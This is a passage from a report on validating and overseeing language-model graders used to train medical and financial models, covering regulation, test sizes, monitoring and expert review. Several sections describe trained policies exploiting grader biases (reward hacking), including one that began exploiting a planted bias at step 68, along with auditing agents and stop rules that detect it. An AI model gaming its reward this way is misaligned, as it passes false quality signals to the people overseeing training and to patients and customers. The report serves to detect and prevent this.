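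The rule very plausibly applies to a training grader if the manufacturer keeps its verdicts on file as evidence that the device meets its requirements, because the grader is then being used for quality work. If the verdicts serve only as rewards, the grader looks more like a development tool, and the manufacturer could argue that validating the finished device is enough. Many companies will use the same grader for both purposes, so the stricter reading seems safer for them.

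Validation is harder when a grader gives different verdicts on the same input. Suzuki tested language models for this inconsistency on a task much like applying a rubric, in which they read public FDA documents on blood glucose meters and decided whether the documents satisfied a stated requirement. Each of 14 commercial services received the same 70 requests five times a day on two days, with the most repeatable settings it allowed. All 14 produced varying output, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one request.

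| Model and service | Requests with a changed verdict on the first day | Chance that two runs give different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, through Azure | 18 of 70 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service | 11 of 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's own service | 6 of 70 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, through Google's Gemini service | 0 of 70 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, on Suzuki's own server | 0 of 70 | 0% |

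The variation in the last column affects change control. Suppose a manufacturer reruns 1,000 old verdicts after updating its grader and finds that 100 have changed. If the grader varies as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did, about 81 would have changed without the update. The manufacturer could still detect an overall shift by repeating the test, but it could not tell which of the 100 verdicts the update had changed.

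A single day's check can also miss variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout the first day, but on the second day it changed one of the 70 verdicts through one Google service and two through another, although its version name had stayed the same. Suzuki's own server returned identical text every time because it used a method that keeps a model's output from depending on which other requests the computer is handling at the same time. When Suzuki turned the method off and sent eight requests at once, 5 of the 70 verdicts changed. The method made processing 18% slower, a fairly small drawback for a grader whose decisions somebody may later have to reconstruct.

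Suzuki notes that no regulation requires identical output, and a consistent grader can still be wrong. The experiment also did not measure accuracy, and its documents were far longer than a typical answer to a patient. A little randomness in the verdicts does limited harm in training, so identical output matters mainly where the verdicts become part of a record.

### The European Union's AI Act

The distinction between regulating products and regulating training is less clear in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and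 achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

Most of these duties concern the finished system, but the required documentation also covers its training. The Act requires the manufacturer to describe how it developed the system, which tools from other companies it used, how it labelled the data, and what it designed the system to optimize. A policy trained on a rubric is optimized for the grader's score, so a manufacturer probably could not complete this part of the file honestly without describing the grader, even though the Act doesn't mention language models as graders or say how accurate they must be.

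The Act also lets a manufacturer make a change without a new assessment if the manufacturer described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. Swapping one grader for another therefore raises much the same questions as it does under an American change control plan.

The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the timing has since changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Suzuki cites, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Manufacturers should take the deadline and the exact duties from the amended text, since older summaries may be wrong.

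### US banking guidance leaves generative AI out

From 2011, banks in the United States managed the risks of their models under a document known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve published this as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

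A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its general risk management practices to decide what controls such tools need. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

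The exclusion of generative and agentic AI oddly separates graders that do the same job. The guidance covers other AI, and it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A reward model that returns a single number, such as the second one in the QuarkMed system, arguably meets this definition because it writes nothing. A grader that reasons in words before scoring the same answer would be excluded because it writes an explanation, even though the explanation makes it easier to check.

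The parts of a grader could fall outside the guidance for different reasons. Some of the checks in GAUGE, the valuation benchmark, are simple software rules, such as whether the balance sheet balances. The guidance excludes these because no statistical or financial theory underlies them. Claude grades the items that need judgment, and the guidance excludes it because it is generative.

### Applying the principles anyway

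A bank might well apply the principles to a grader voluntarily, since it has to manage the risk anyway and its staff already know the method. Under the guidance, work on a model starts with a clear statement of its purpose, and using the model for anything else adds uncertainty. Moving a grader from a benchmark to a training loop is such a change, so a bank that had validated a grader for ranking finished models would need to reassess it before using its scores as rewards.

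Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts and normally comes before first use. The first, conceptual soundness, examines the design and its assumptions, so a reviewer would read the rubric and the reward formula. By reading these for Fin-PRM, the financial process reward model, a reviewer could have found that a wrong answer can pass if it names enough of the required concepts. This review needs no new data and may take less effort than any other safeguard.

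The second part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what actually happened. A credit model predicts defaults, and the bank eventually learns who defaulted. A grader predicts an expert's opinion, so it is natural to compare its scores with analysts' scores, but agreement shows only that the grader reproduces their judgment. According to the guidance, when a design relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes can help evaluate that judgment too. Ben Shoham and colleagues came closest to doing this at Intuit. They found that the grader's scores poorly predicted the estimated effect on profit among models that hadn't trained on those scores. A validator would probably regard this as a serious finding about the grader.

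Under the guidance, the third part, monitoring, should detect changes in products, clients or markets. A training grader also needs monitoring because training shifts the model toward answers the grader wrongly rewards. A quarterly check would suit a credit model, but a training run can end within days, so the bank would have to check the grader during the run.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. For a grader, this would mean a financial expert outside the team that trains the policy, with the authority to reject the rubric or stop the run. A second language model can offer criticism and may be independent of the team, but it has no standing in the organization and may share the first grader's gaps in knowledge. A panel of models could therefore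 support effective challenge but could hardly provide it alone.

How much of this effort a grader deserves depends on its materiality, which the guidance bases on a model's purpose and how much business relies on it. The grader that Vanguard used to improve search queries would rank fairly low, since a poor query mostly wastes an employee's time. One that trains an assistant to explain mortgage terms to customers would rank higher. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share. Suppose a bank uses one grader to train assistants for mortgage customers, financial advisers and complaints staff. If the grader tends to pass answers that leave out fees, all three assistants may learn to leave them out, and validators who review each assistant separately might treat the fault as minor each time.

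Most banks would rent the grader, or buy a policy that a supplier had already trained with one. Under SR 26-2, the principles still apply when suppliers withhold code and data. The bank should learn how the product works and what data went into it, and check its results. It can at least run its own cases through a rented grader, but if it buys a finished policy, it may never learn that a grader was used. It therefore has to ask what supplied the rewards and whether experts checked them. Abou Mrad and colleagues give hospitals similar advice about the origin of training labels.

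One idea in the FDA's discussion paper might help with this. Developers of foundation models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications. The contents Innolitics lists include the origin of the training data and known failures in healthcare, but not a description of the grader. If the file included one, a hospital's supplier could rely on it without the developer having to publish its methods.

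### What bank examiners do in the meantime

In April the three agencies said they planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued this request for information by early December, and any guidance based on the answers would come after it.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that bank examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a common set of questions, document requests and risk levels for their examiners. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were increasing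 their efforts to contain AI's risks. So a bank may have to explain its grader to an examiner without guidance on what a good explanation would contain.

The most developed text is a framework that the OCC announced on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, following an executive order, and is not a description of a system's abilities. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest (OCC, 2026). It therefore fills part of the gap, but only for examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

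The framework has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring, supplier risk and independent challenge. A bank may classify a system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

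A training grader is hard to classify this way. It takes no action outside the training loop, so judged on its own it could end up in the lowest risk category. But nobody reviews most of its verdicts during training, and their consequences appear later in what the policy tells customers. It seems more sensible to give the grader at least the same category as the policy it trains, although the framework's opening principles don't address this case.

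Expectations for supplier oversight may become clearer first. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include proposed guidance on the risks of relying on other companies, which the agency published for comment on 11 September. All these texts concern banks, but investment advisers and brokers answer mainly to securities regulators. An investment firm that trains a model to write memos or advise clients can't assume that its own regulator will accept a method that satisfies a bank examiner.

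### The texts compared

| Text | Status | What it asks for | Does it mention automated grading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Exploratory, sets no policy | Views on benchmarks and clinical confirmation in proportion to risk | Yes. Independence would also apply to a language model that judges a device's answers |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, 2025 | Guidance, though a manufacturer must follow its authorized plan to use it | Justified reference standards and separate test data for planned changes | It sets no thresholds for language-model graders |
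| US quality system regulation, with ISO 13485 | Binding | Validation of software used in the quality system, including after changes | No, but it can cover a grader whose verdicts serve as quality evidence |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with dates that depend on the July 2026 amendment | Risk management, data control, oversight, and records of how the manufacturer trained the system | No, but the records should reveal what the system learned to optimize |
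| Federal Reserve SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, April 2026 | Guidance, not enforceable, with generative and agentic AI out of scope | Validation, monitoring and effective challenge | No |
| OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | Resource for examiners, creates no duties for banks | Attention to controls in proportion to the consequences of failure | None of its 16 components is specifically about it |

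## How people can oversee a grader

A grader can give over a million verdicts in a training run, and experts have time to check a few thousand at most, so it matters which ones they check and when. A faulty criterion is easiest to fix before training starts. But some faults appear only after the policy has learned to exploit them, and others only when someone reads the finished model's answers without the rubric.

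### Before training

Experts should begin with the rubric, because even a perfect grader will apply a bad rubric as written. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, cites an experiment in which training with rubrics written without a reference answer led to a lower HealthBench score (32.0) than training with rubrics written with one (35.9). A physician may therefore contribute more by writing one good answer for the rubric's author to work from than by editing the finished criteria. People who edit a rubric also notice wrong criteria more easily than missing ones, so it helps to list the worst things an answer could say before reading the rubric, then check that it penalizes each one.

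The experts then label a test set of answers, ideally with two experts labeling each answer separately and without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should be able to answer "not sure", because a forced guess would count as evidence for or against the grader. Fox and colleagues ran a small audit of this kind on clinical notes, in which a reviewer answered 70 questions in 58 minutes. When two graders had disagreed about whether a note contained a fact, the reviewer could abstain, and didn't know which grader had given which verdict or whether the note was an original or an altered copy.

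When developers can find only one expert, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes checking whether the model matches the expert more closely than non-expert people do. A bank with one senior credit analyst could compare its grader with several trainees on cases the analyst has labelled. If the grader matches the analyst more closely, it is a better choice than the trainees for labelling the remaining cases, though it may still not be good enough to train a model.

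### How many dangerous failures to test

The test set should include answers with known dangerous failures, such as recommending ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin. If a grader misses a share p of such failures, its chance of catching all n in the test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A grader that catches all of 300 dangerous failures has a miss rate below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Each miss raises the number of cases needed to support the same bound.

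| Failures missed in the test | Cases needed for a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Developers may need the larger numbers of cases even when the grader is good. A grader that misses 0.5% of dangerous failures has only a 22% chance of catching all 299, so a developer who prepares exactly 300 cases will probably need more.

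Testing a grader on 300 ordinary answers would show far less about how often it misses dangerous failures than testing it on 300 answers with planted failures. If 2% of ordinary answers contain a dangerous failure, 300 of them contain about six. A grader that caught all six could still have a miss rate as high as 39%, and one that approved everything would still be right about 98% of the answers. To find 300 dangerous failures among ordinary answers, people would have to read 15,000 answers, which would take 2,500 hours at ten minutes per answer, compared with 50 hours to check 300 answers with planted failures.

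The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the failures the grader will encounter. Testing a grader on 300 answers with tenfold overdoses doesn't show whether it will notice missing warnings. The graders in Ghafouri's experiment caught most planted faults but missed most of the misreported values. A developer who wants a 1% bound for each of eight kinds of failure needs about 2,400 cases, 300 for each kind. The set also needs correct answers, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every failure. Preferably, these are the same answers without the planted error. In finance, the pairs could be investment memos with and without a loan condition that would force early repayment.

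### During training

A grader can pass this test and become unreliable later, because the policy no longer writes the kind of answers the experts labelled. Experts therefore need to label new samples as training proceeds. The same arithmetic gives a sample size of 60, since a habit that appears in 5% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many. Some of the 60 should be chosen at random and the rest from the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely to contain false credits.

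The checks also have to be frequent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted biases, one policy began exploiting its grader at step 68, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late to prevent it. The team also built an auditing agent, a language model that looks for signs of such exploitation in the policy's answers without access to the grader. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. Natural biases are probably weaker and harder to spot, but an agent like this could at least choose which answers the experts read.

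A separate panel of models can check more answers than people can. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models score the policy's answers to the same 300 prompts every 25 steps. Over about 475 steps, that makes 19 checks and some 17,000 gradings. The panel shouldn't see the training grader's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise a grader's independence. In its experiment, graders scored the same answers with and without a random low score presented as the result of an earlier evaluation.

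The developer should decide in advance what result will stop a training run. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule that stops training when a score the policy isn't trained on falls twice in a row, and keeps the best earlier version. In simulated training runs, some of which peaked and then got worse, the rule stopped 99% of the runs that got worse and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point would have ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss, the quantity the algorithm tries to reduce, stopped only 38% of the runs that got worse.

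The rule would also have worked for the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak grader. Checking the policy on HealthBench at steps 200, 350 and 450 would have shown two falls in a row, and the rule would have restored the version from step 200. But real scores are noisier than simulated ones. If a policy's quality is constant and its measured score varies at random, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. A better rule would require the panel's score to fall by more than its margin of error while the training reward keeps rising, because that divergence distinguishes reward hacking from random variation.

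An average can also stay level while a rare, dangerous behavior becomes more common. It seems sensible to add a second rule that pauses the run if an expert confirms that even one highly rewarded answer is dangerous, regardless of the average.

### Before release

In the last check, professionals compare answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which is which. They shouldn't see the grader's scores. They also shouldn't use the rubric, because in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, models judging without it preferred the untrained model. With 100 pairs of answers to different questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 60–40 preference but not a 55–45 one.

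Ordinary questions are right for this stage because it measures how often the model gives dangerous answers, rather than how often the grader misses them. If professionals find no dangerous answers among 300, that supports a true rate below 1%, provided they would notice every one. But they may miss most of them, as physicians did with the errors planted in messages to patients. If they notice only a third of dangerous answers, the same result supports only a rate below 3%.

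### MedJUDGE

In their review of 49 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, the most detailed scheme for deciding how much checking a medical grader needs. Its requirements fall under three pillars.

Validity concerns whether the grader measures what it should. The scoring method must suit the task, and the grader must come from a different model family than the model it grades. Safety covers the grader's errors. Its scores must vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers or the format of the scale changes, and their correlation with answer length must be below 0.2. Further tests check whether the grader treats patient groups unequally or fails to separate minor errors from life-threatening ones. Accountability covers expert validation, monitoring after release and record-keeping.

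How strict the requirements are depends on the clinical risk.

| | Tier A (low risk) | Tier B (moderate risk) | Tier C (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Research and teaching | Supports care, but a person checks the output first | Directly informs a patient's care |
| Example | Summarizing literature | Checking the quality of clinical notes | Triage or medication alerts |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists from several sites | Panels at several institutions, with replication |
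| Highest error rate for the whole system | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Monitoring | Fixed, recorded model version | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous, with cases whose answers are known |

Li and colleagues count any component that scores, filters or ranks clinical content as a judge, including the reward in a training loop. They have the developer add experts until one more changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05, rather than prescribing a number.

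The evidence for MedJUDGE shows that the problems it addresses are common. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias and 13 involved no human evaluators. Nobody has shown that following the scheme prevents harm, and Li and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework whose requirements are hypotheses to test.

The error limits look especially weak. Li and colleagues derive the 30% limit from the highest macro F1 between HealthBench physicians, 0.73, treating the remaining 0.27 as a rate of disagreement, but the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. This disagreement makes the 5% limit almost impossible to verify for open-ended answers, because even a perfect grader would appear to exceed it when compared with one physician. The Mayo Clinic grader, which had some of the best agreement in medicine, disagreed with the physicians' consensus on 6.9% of exchanges and would fail Tier C.

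For several graders that work in sequence, the scheme calculates the chance that at least one makes an error:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate of each grader)^(number of graders)

Three graders that are each wrong 15% of the time have a 39% chance of at least one error if their mistakes are independent. Li and colleagues write that this chance rises when the graders tend to make the same mistakes, but their own formula gives a lower chance, about 19% for a correlation of 0.6. The formula is right, because fewer answers are affected when the graders make mistakes on the same ones. A chain of near-identical graders would therefore look safer under this limit, although Li and colleagues want graders from different families. The tiers are reasonable for planning the work, but a developer shouldn't treat the percentages as safety standards.

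In finance, the OCC's framework for bank examiners also allows systems to be classified by what could happen if they fail, but it has no tests or error limits for graders. An investment firm could use the same tiers, with internal research in A, drafts that an adviser checks in B, and advice that goes straight to a client in C.

### The limits of expert review

Expert review often involves few people. Among the 36 healthcare studies that involved people, the median number of evaluators was three. One reason is the time that review takes. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about hospital stays, or about seven minutes per statement.

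The checks in this section would be expensive too. Two experts who each spend ten minutes per answer on 300 dangerous and 300 correct answers need 200 hours in total. At the same pace, labelling 60 answers at each of 19 checks takes one expert another 190 hours, and a final review of 300 answers by two experts takes 100. The 490 hours would cost about $48,000 at roughly $98 an hour, the rate implied by the rubric-writing costs of Shah and colleagues. Grading a 100-step run with a cheap model costs about $43. A developer can reuse much of the first test set, but many skip the experts because they cost so much more than the grading.

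Reviewers who see the grader's verdict may adopt it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), from researchers at Stanford, the Mayo Clinic and other institutions, reports the closest experiment to a real audit. A clinician decided whether each of 32 patients was eligible for a clinical trial, without seeing the majority verdict from five differently worded GPT-5 prompts. The clinician's decision differed from the majority verdict in 15 cases. After reading the model's reasoning, the clinician switched to its verdict in 4 of these cases, called 10 ambiguous and kept the original decision in 1.

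The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to a real difference in interpretation over whether a patient's record must prove eligibility or a later visit can settle it. They may be right, but the design can't rule out that the clinician simply deferred. The clinician reconsidered only the cases of disagreement, so agreement could only rise. A fairer test would also reopen some of the 17 cases of agreement and sometimes show arguments for the wrong verdict. The experiment had only one clinician, and the researchers deliberately picked many cases on which automated systems disagreed.

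*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures don't predict what would happen with a real system.

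The effect was much smaller when Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct first judgment. Researchers often measure such influence as the weight of advice:

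weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (advice − first score)

A physician who first gives an answer 2 points, then sees the grader's score of 4 and settles on 3, has moved halfway toward the grader's score, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

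Moving towards good advice is sensible when treating a patient, but it makes an audit less reliable. Suppose experts working alone would reject 20 of a grader's 100 verdicts. If seeing the verdicts leads them to accept half of those 20, the grader's apparent error rate falls from 20% to 10% even though the grader hasn't improved. Deference could also prevent one of MedJUDGE's alarms from working. The alarm triggers a review when people override more than 15% of verdicts, but a low override rate may mean only that nobody is checking carefully.

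Some evidence suggests that professionals are harder to sway in their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies reporting strong deference used paid online workers or unfamiliar tasks. All four studies that found no deference had experts doing their own kind of work. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wouldn't show whether a physician had followed one wrong suggestion.

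There seems to be no published experiment on whether financial analysts change their judgments after seeing an automated grade. Researchers could easily run one by attaching a false grade to half of the investment memos described earlier.

How well people catch a model's mistakes can depend on what the model shows them and how much work a correction takes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check facts in AI-written sentences with help from a fact-checking model. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than workers without help. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did no worse than workers without help when the model was wrong, and better when it was right. This help stopped improving their results once they had more practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an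 experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Hiding the model's grade until the reviewer has recorded their own judgment is a more dependable safeguard than awareness, and it adds almost no work.

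### How much review is enough

Lighter review lets people spend their time where they improve the result. In the fact-checking experiment, the model alone was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of the workers was correct on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers also saw the evidence. Having people check every sentence would have cost more and been less accurate.

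Li and colleagues also favour lighter requirements for low-risk uses. Under MedJUDGE, a Tier A grader needs experts from only one site and no test against deliberate manipulation. Genovese and colleagues report that a grader reviewing medical answers cut about six hours of clinicians' work to 35 minutes and caught mistakes that a human reviewer had missed.

Genovese and colleagues argue that a grader's proper role alongside clinicians is "supportive rather than substitutive". They fear that models will end up certifying one another with no person involved at any stage. Two of them, Collaco and Wood, also worked on the Mayo Clinic grader, so their caution isn't based only on poor graders. Li and colleagues list similar objections from the developers of two frameworks for human evaluation. QUEST's developers consider it problematic to have language models evaluate language models, and CLEVER's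 developers call it circular. MedJUDGE addresses this by combining different model families with human panels.

The fact-checking results also show a weakness in sending people only the uncertain cases. The published accuracies imply that the model made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences it was confident about, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a person. In medicine, those confident errors could include ones caused by gaps in knowledge that the policy and the grader share.

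A task can also look low-risk because nobody sees the harm. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* gives the example of software that screens patients for clinical trials. Staff will notice if the software accepts an unsuitable patient, but nobody reviews the suitable patients it wrongly rejects, who may lose a last chance of treatment. Checking only the accepted patients would never find these errors.

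For low-risk work, checking fewer cases seems better than not checking some kinds at all. A tool that rewords search queries might need only 30 known failures, enough to support a claim that the grader misses fewer than 10%, plus a small random sample that includes confident verdicts and rejected answers. A model that advises on insulin doses needs at least 300 known failures of each dangerous kind, and reviewers who haven't seen the grades.
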